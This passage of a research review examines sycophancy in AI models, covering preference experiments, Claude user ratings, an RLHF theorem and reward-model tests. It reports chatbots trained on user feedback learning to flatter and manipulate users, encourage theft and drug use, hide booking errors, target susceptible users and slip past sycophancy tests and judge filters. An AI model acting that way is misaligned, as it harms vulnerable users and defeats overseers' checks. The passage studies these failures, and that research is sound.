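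The false responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 candidates using a preference model's scores. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how hard convincing falsehoods are to spot, but they are weak evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

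*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States who had something at stake. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the main analyses were fixed in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, for example in a dispute with relatives. They then read a reply that either affirmed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

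The table gives the estimated effect of receiving affirmation instead of disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
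| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |

Affirmation raised approval but made people less willing to apologise or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants described the affirming chatbot as "objective" and "fair", so many apparently did not realise that it was simply taking their side. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence.

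The live chat is weaker evidence about accuracy than its effect on ratings might suggest. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A participant who had behaved well could therefore face a chatbot that condemned them. The result shows that people like endorsement more than condemnation, but it does not establish that they like endorsement more than an accurate answer. The imagined conflicts come closer to testing that because the forum's verdict provides an independent standard, although a popular verdict on a family dispute can also be wrong.

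None of the three experiments included a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues report that people often interpreted neutral replies as affirmation.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots and chose which one to continue with. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user. People chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say they did so because it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the questioning chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

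In another of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. The affirming chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognising the user's strengths. The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants valued feeling supported, but did not mistake the affirming chatbot for a better source of advice. A classifier that labels a grateful reply +1 would not record whether the user was grateful for support or for advice.

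These chatbots affirmed users whether or not they deserved it, and some users surely did. The study therefore shows that people like affirmation, but it doesn't separately measure how they respond to unwarranted affirmation.

### When more flattery stops helping

Naveed and Fain found that participants were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy first. They also tested how approval changes with the amount of sycophancy, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. They first measured how accurate each version was when a user repeatedly argued for a different answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to prioritise accuracy, 59.6% for the default version with no special instructions, and 8.7% for a version told to agree even at the expense of the facts.

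Participants also trusted the accurate version less than the default. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one extremely, did no better than the default on respect, trust or satisfaction, and the extreme version was far less accurate than the default. Each of the two studies had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference in approval.

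Flattery can lower approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Participants saw a large increase in sycophancy between the affirmative and sycophantic replies. They rated the AI higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but in most conditions their ratings fell once the replies became sycophantic.

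This finding is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. Suppose people rate criticism 4 out of 7, moderate support 5.5 and blatant flattery 5. In an experiment that compares only criticism with flattery, they would prefer flattery, even though they like moderate support best. Training on these ratings would lead an agent towards moderate support and away from compliments that users recognise as excessive.

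Training on inferred approval would not necessarily discourage flattery that users fail to recognise. The founder of the meal-delivery business might distrust a review that calls the plan a work of genius. A review that calmly says it is reasonable to assume customers will stay for three years would seem more expert, and so would do more damage.

### Whether sycophancy research measures perception

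Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers often don't ask any humans before claiming that models seek human approval. They reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy, which include giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", inserting misleading keywords or images, and having another model grade the response. None of the studies they examined directly measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic behaviour. One used crowdworkers, but only to assess the model's overall performance.

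Benchmark results can be hard to interpret because a model that abandons a correct answer when challenged might be easily confused rather than agreeable, and a model that adjusts its answer to the user's background might be personalising it appropriately. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling such behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured how people perceive it.

The criticism applies less to the experiments described above, which asked thousands of people for their reactions. It does undermine the common practice of showing that a model agrees too much and then assuming that its users like the agreement.

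### How users rated conversations with Claude

Experiments can only approximate what people do with a chatbot at home. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Claude models rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. The models' severity ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time.

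Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Moderate and severe cases of this type most often arose through sycophantic validation. In some of the severe cases, users believed they were being stalked or had a divine mission, and Claude responded with words such as "CONFIRMED".

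The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true in every subject area, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones does not fully explain it.

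The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Where users had apparently adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, and most of these users continued to believe what Claude had told them. Where users had acted against their own values or judgement, ratings were well below average, and users often expressed regret. Some came back to complain ("It wasn't me," as one summary of these conversations puts it) after sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

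These ratings are valuable because they come from real users with real problems, but they don't prove that users preferred the harmful content. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user who spent two hours discussing a breakup might give a thumbs-up for Claude's patience. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful responses. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

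The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. Choosing responses by the model's scores did not change the share of disempowering responses much. The model, which was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, was therefore less favourable to such responses than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them.

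### Differences between tasks and users

People can penalise a bad answer only if they notice it's bad. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did better on the easier misconceptions, and Claude's users gave low ratings when a message had visibly backfired. Code is easier to check than personal advice. In the Claude data, fewer than 1% of software conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

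Sycophancy can be a problem in technical work too. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could prevent people from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task. Users may not check an answer even when they could, particularly when it confirms what they already think.

People also differ in what they prefer. In the choice between three chatbots, 45.4% did not pick the affirming one. Cheng and colleagues found that the average preference for affirmation held across demographic groups, personalities and levels of experience with AI, but each participant tried only one kind of adviser, so the average can hide many people who would have preferred the other kind. An agent that trains one shared model on everyone's reactions would tend to give everyone what the majority prefers, even a founder who wants criticism.

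Asking people what they want doesn't settle whether they approve of agreement more than accuracy. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. In a survey of 228 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants considered emotional support much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. Yet emotional support was a large part of what attracted other people to the affirming chatbot once they had tried it. Both preferences could be sincere, since people may want the truth in general and still find it unpleasant at a particular moment.

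### Approval at the time and later

The longest experiment found little sign that users tire of flattery, which might otherwise lead an agent that kept learning to correct itself. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. People consistently found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the other two and felt better after talking to it. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

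By then, users of the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one. They rated their interactions with other people at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that they became less satisfied because the affirming chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication.

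If chatbots do make users' friends seem a little less understanding, approval labels would probably never reflect it, because users have no obvious reason to blame the chatbot or mention the change in their next reply. If a message goes wrong, the user may return the same day and complain. Ratings collected after the outcome is known would help more with messages that go wrong than with changes in how users see their friends.

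### The rater's state of mind

Approval may also depend on the rater's emotional state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress, for instance after hours of reading about abuse, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This would differ from ordinary sycophancy because the preference would depend on how the annotator feels while judging the response, which need not agree with anything the user believes.

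Their argument starts from a simple average. Suppose a response would normally win a comparison with probability *p*₀, a fraction *f* of judgements comes from annotators under stress, and stress raises that probability by *δ*. The overall probability is then

*p* = *p*₀ + *fδ*.

If stress affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response in those cases, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't remove this three-point shift, because the error is systematic and doesn't average out. The reward model learns to treat the shift as a difference in quality, and optimisation can then enlarge it.

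Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they appear. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (200 - 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit, but have not measured the effect. Most evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to versions of one open model from three stages of training, to check whether the measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not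 show that annotators' stress caused any differences between the versions. Testing that would require controlled experiments, or company records of what each annotator saw and how their choices changed.

The idea may matter more for users than for annotators, although the proposal concerns only annotators. People often ask for advice about a breakup because they are upset about it, whereas an annotator's bad day has no particular connection to the next prompt. If distress makes people approve more of validation, training on their replies would make the model more validating in the conversations where poor judgement does the most harm. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, but the researchers did not test whether distress itself changed how users rated the responses.

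## Why optimising approval can increase agreement

If people approve of supportive responses even modestly more than critical ones, training on their approval can produce an agent that is almost always supportive. Shapira and colleagues explain why mathematically for RLHF, but their analysis applies to any training that maximises a reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

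### The optimised policy

The usual training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, which is the model's policy before this training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a number *β*. A large *β* makes departures cheap, so training pursues the reward harder. If training finds the best possible policy for a given prompt, that policy is

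*π*₁(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*.

Here *y* is a possible response, *π*₀(*y*) is its probability under the base policy, *π*₁(*y*) is its probability after training, and *r*(*y*) is its reward. The weight e^(*βr*(*y*)) grows quickly with the reward. *Z* is the average weight of the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent that reviews business plans initially sends flattering reviews 30% of the time and candid ones 70%. As before, 70% of users are pleased by the flattering review and 50% by the candid one, so the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. At *β* = 5, the weights are e^3.5, about 33.1, and e^2.5, about 12.2. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 9.9 for flattery and 8.5 for candour. Their sum, *Z*, is about 18.5, so the new share of flattering reviews is 9.9/18.5, or 54%.

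| *β* | Flattering reviews | Users who are pleased | Users who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 56% | 65% |
| 5 | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% | 42% |
| 20 | 96% | 69% | 32% |

Half of all users would be pleased with a candid review, but only 4% receive one at *β* = 20. Approval rises by 13 percentage points, and the share of users who benefit falls by half.

These values of *β* are meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. If the developer used the labels +1 and -1, the average rewards would be 0.4 and 0, the gap between them would double, and each row of the table would occur at half the *β*. The example therefore can't show how much a particular product will drift.

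### The covariance theorem

The central theorem gives the change in any behaviour, which could be flattery, agreement with a false belief, or the use of bullet points. Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

(rate of *g* after training) - (rate of *g* before) = Cov(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those that don't. It is calculated under the base policy, that is, over the responses the model already gives. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

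*p*(1 - *p*)(*m*₁ - *m*₀),

where *p* is the base rate of the behaviour, *m*₁ is the average weight of responses that show it, and *m*₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example at *β* = 5, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (33.1 - 12.2), or about 4.4. Dividing by 18.5 gives 0.24, the increase from 30% to 54%.

If the base policy never flatters, *p* is 0 and nothing changes, because this kind of training only reweights responses the model might already give. Nothing changes either if flattering and candid reviews earn the same reward, since *m*₁ then equals *m*₀.

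Shapira and colleagues point out that *p*(1 - *p*) is close to zero when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes, which almost eliminates the effect. But this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. With the same rewards, an agent that starts by flattering 1% of users ends up flattering only 2.7% at *β* = 5, but 36% at *β* = 20. A real training run might produce less flattery than this, because it samples a limited number of responses and could miss rare flattering ones altogether.

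### The mean-gap condition

When *β* is small, e^(*βr*) is approximately 1 + *βr*, and the change in the behaviour is approximately

*β* × *p*(1 - *p*) × (average reward with the behaviour - average reward without it).

For the business plans this is 0.042*β*. At *β* = 1 that is an increase of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from the exact formula. Under weak optimisation, flattery increases if flattering responses have the higher average reward and decreases if candid ones do. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. A developer can estimate it before training by scoring a sample of responses.

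In RLHF, the gap comes from annotators' comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the formula for reward models fits the annotators' choices exactly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing response. The log-odds of a probability *q* are ln(*q*/(1 - *q*)), which is 0 for an even split, 0.41 for 60% and -4.60 for 1%.

Because the average is over log-odds, the gap can be negative even when most comparisons favour agreement. Suppose 90% of flattering reviews are mild and are preferred to a candid review 60% of the time. The other 10% call the plan a work of genius and are preferred only 1% of the time. Flattering reviews are then preferred in 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 - 0.1 × 4.60, or about -0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce flattery.

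In this example, the reduction lasts only until *β* reaches about 0.1. As training makes the extravagant reviews rarer, the overall rate of flattery comes to depend on the mild ones. At *β* = 1, flattery rises from 30% to 37%, and nearly all of it is mild. That would fit the experiments in which people rated moderate support above obvious flattery.

Rare responses with very high rewards can also reverse the direction in which flattery changes. Suppose every flattering review scores 1, while 95% of candid reviews score 0 and 5% are so useful that they score 5. Flattery has the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and at *β* = 0.25 its share of reviews rises from 30% to 33%. But exponential weighting favours extreme rewards, so at *β* = 1 the few outstanding candid reviews reduce flattery's share to 12%. A few flattering reviews with very high rewards could have the opposite effect. A small test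 run therefore might not reveal what a longer one would do.

Real preferences may also not fit the reward model's formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which annotators lean towards agreement by 0.32 in log-odds, yet the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They prove that the rewards will always favour agreement if annotators' lean towards it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is wrong by one percentage point on average, a lean of more than 0.11 is enough, which corresponds to agreement winning about 53% of comparisons.

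### Tests on reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user also states a belief or an objection. In one, the user asks "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" and says they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

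The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30-40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing *N* acts much like increasing *β*, except that only the ranking of the scores matters. If every flattering review outscored every candid one, even by a tiny margin, an agent that flattered 30% of the time would send a flattering review in 51% of cases with *N* = 2 and 94% with *N* = 8.

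As predicted, sycophancy rose with *N* on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on those where it scored correction higher. This match was likely from the start, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. The test does show that a gap measured on responses written on instruction also predicts the effect of selecting among a different model's ordinary responses. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

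The 30-40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have scored that style rather than the agreement. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

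### The Starling result and other exceptions

Some reward models don't encourage sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) tested whether a model's comments on a poem change when the user claims to like or dislike it, a test taken from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Starling-LM, which was trained with a reward model called Starling-RM, was only marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model it was built from. Using Starling-RM to select the best of up to 32 comments by OpenChat-3.5 clearly reduced sycophancy, but using another reward model, UltraRM, increased it.

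Starling-RM learned only from synthetic preferences, meaning choices made by a language model, while UltraRM learned from both human and synthetic ones. This difference suggests that the bias comes from people, but Papadatos and Freedman note that the model behind Starling's synthetic data was itself sycophantic. They also suggest that Starling-RM, the smaller of the two, may have been too weak to learn the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the bias comes from people. It fitted a reward model to the choices of Google's Gemma, which followed Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although those principles explicitly discourage it.

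Studies of complete training pipelines also find both increases and decreases in sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models had already reached at least 92% of their later score after supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained models gave up correct answers when a user merely objected, while base models largely did not. This behaviour was also present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026)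 reports a 3.6-fold increase between one pair of models and a roughly tenfold decrease between another.

This variation is compatible with the theorem, in which the reward determines whether sycophancy increases or decreases. But it is evidence against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in released models. For an agent that learns from its users, supervised fine-tuning may matter mainly because it determines how much sycophancy there is to amplify.

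However, the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* overstates the evidence, because at least two of the three models learned mostly from choices that no person had made. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT model judged the responses for Tülu 3, and that for almost half of OLMo 3's pairs, developers labelled a large model's response as better than a small model's, regardless of their content.

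Blank and colleagues found that this last method can increase sycophancy even when the data contains no preference for agreement. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. After preference training, the rate at which OLMo 3 did so rose from 12% to 32%. Training on only the pairs from these two models gave 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave 0.6%. Although the data contained no obvious examples of caving in, training rewarded whatever distinguished the large model from the small one, including its greater sycophancy.

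Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the reward while keeping the starting model and training method the same. A language model scored responses according to values such as supportiveness, and its instructions for that value rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each, they trained one small model to pursue the value and another to pursue its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models that pursued the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. The effect is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

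### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why an annotator might favour agreement. The agreeing response may seem kinder, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief, or the annotator may share the belief and think the response is correct. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. The researchers therefore conjecture that such "author-coupled" feedback produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than feedback from independent annotators.

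Feedback from an agent's users is author-coupled by design, because the person who made the request also reacts to the response. The founder who assumes that customers will stay for three years writes the plan, reads the agent's review and sends the reply that the classifier labels. An independent annotator might have no opinion about how long meal-delivery customers stay, or might know that three years is unrealistic. Independent annotators would help less with common misconceptions, because many annotators would share them. Developers can also ask several annotators to judge the same response and look for disagreement, whereas usually only one user reacts to an agent's response.

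Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A good test would have real users and independent annotators compare the same pairs of responses to the users' requests, then train a separate model on each group's choices. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who measured how often people preferred the more agreeable response in three existing datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers whom researchers asked to judge as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

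| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | -2.3 |

The last row fits the conjecture. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, real users favoured agreement much more than crowdworkers playing the part of a user did. The results by stakes fit it too. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

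Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than real users did. The conjecture is plausible, especially for personal matters, but the datasets also differ in their requests, responses, raters and instructions. Any of these differences could explain the pattern, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own request.

### Repeated rounds of feedback and training

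An agent that keeps learning from its users goes through this process many times. After the first round, the trained policy becomes the base policy for the next. If the rewards stay the same, the second round multiplies the same weights in again:

*π*₂(*y*) ∝ *π*₁(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) × e^(2*βr*(*y*)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Two rounds at *β* = 5 therefore have the same effect as one round at *β* = 10, and four have the same effect as one at *β* = 20. The business-plan agent would go from 30% flattery to 54%, 76%, 90% and 96%.

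The penalty for moving away from the base policy does not prevent this, because each round uses the previous version as the base. If every round used the original model instead, with the same *β* and rewards, flattery would stay at 54%. A developer could also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

Gradual drift is hard to notice. Suppose each round uses a *β* of only 0.1. No single round would raise flattery by more than half a percentage point, so a test comparing each version with the previous one would probably find nothing. Yet 200 rounds would raise flattery to 96%. An agent retrained every five hours, the fastest schedule Cursor has described, would complete 200 rounds in about six weeks. This calculation assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that users' tastes stay the same, so it illustrates how small changes accumulate and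 does not predict what would happen at Cursor.

In practice, each round also collects new feedback, which can correct some mistakes. If a reward model scores extravagant praise too highly, the agent starts to produce it, users complain, and the next reward model scores it lower. An agent trained repeatedly on old feedback would not get this correction.

As the agent gives a type of response less often, it gets less feedback on that type. The business-plan agent initially sends 700 candid reviews out of 1,000, enough to estimate their approval rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Once 96% of its reviews are flattering, only about 40 out of 1,000 are candid, and the standard error is about 8 points. If users began to prefer candour, the agent would be slow to detect it.

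Collecting more feedback also can't correct for a preference that users really have. If flattery pleases 70% of founders and candour pleases 50%, each new round of feedback will show the same gap, and the agent will be trained on it again.

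## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

If users reward flattery and a model sometimes flatters, training on their approval should make it flatter more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots repeatedly on the reactions of simulated users and looked for feedback gaming, in which a model gets positive feedback by influencing or deceiving the person giving it.

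### Four settings with simulated users

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the chatbot held conversations based on some of these, while a second model played the user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the second model assigned to each. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 would give a reward of 7.2.

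The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They had tried asking the simulated users for clicks directly, but could not get them to click sparingly. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these examples, making its responses more like the positive ones and less like the negative ones. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and they repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

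| Setting | Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
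| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Taking the risk, which then turned out to be enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user into it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to replace the stock exactly so nobody would notice.

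Before training, Llama behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some of the advice conversations and a strong tendency to agree about politics. The training method had no special way to discover new behaviour, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The researchers suggest that training picked up on subtle differences between ordinary responses. A slightly more permissive reply would earn a slightly better rating, and the next round would start from a more permissive chatbot. Repeated training can therefore produce behaviour that was too rare to find in a single round.

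The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Training models only to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In these experiments, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward the harmful behaviour. That is reasonable for booking, since no user can see the tool's error message, but not for therapy, where many people would appreciate being talked out of a relapse. They therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement and had profiles describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sensible advice and had profiles describing them as independent.

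Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small group can matter because the formula for the optimised policy applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt included the user's profile. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would change its average rating by 0.02 × 4 - 0.98 × 4, or -3.84. A chatbot that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain 0.08. That gain is tiny, but the other 98% of users' ratings don't offset it, because they concern different conversations.

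In some follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The chatbot learned to target them even faster than when profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because that warning had made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, neither the profiles nor the opening messages distinguished the groups, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded this behaviour.

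A model trained on annotators' choices usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can only learn what wins approval from annotators in general. An agent trained on its users' reactions can draw on each user's messages, and often their saved profile.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In its reasoning about a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days, it planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take a small dose. When the same man was given different character traits, it urged him not to. This reasoning is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because the researchers had instructed it to keep questioning its own motives, and a model's written reasoning does not always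 reflect how it reached its answer.

### Why standard sycophancy tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two tests from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. One checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it changes its comments on a text when the user states an opinion of it. Training often had no effect on either score, even for chatbots that had learned to encourage theft or drug use. When only 2% of the therapy users had been susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

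The tests did not include the kinds of requests or users on which the chatbots had learned to misbehave. A chatbot can encourage a gambler and still correct a wrong quiz answer. The misbehaviour also spread beyond the training situations, in ways the tests were poorly suited to detect. For example, the chatbot trained to give risky advice lied consistently about bookings, a task it had never been trained on.

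If the business-plan agent flattered only founders who sounded anxious, a test using neutral questions could easily miss the flattery. A better test would use the product's own conversations and compare responses to different kinds of user. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could recognise harmful responses in the therapy and politics conversations but often missed the subtler ones about bookings and risky advice.

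### Safety data and filters

They tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

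The other was to have GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful responses;
- a written set of principles to apply;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, removing anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with the harmful conversations added to the negative examples instead of discarded.

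Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. It backfired in the booking setting, where the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon find out that a booking did not exist, but they might never realize that a remark about the weather was meant to hide an error. The judge could see the error messages, and its instructions even listed hiding them as an example of deception.

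The failures had two causes. With bookings and risky advice, the judge missed many subtle cases, which then went into training as good examples. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them, apparently by generalising from borderline responses that the judge had accepted. A filter on the business-plan agent could fail in the second way. It might remove every review that calls a weak plan brilliant, while the agent still learns from reviews that just don't mention the three-year assumption.

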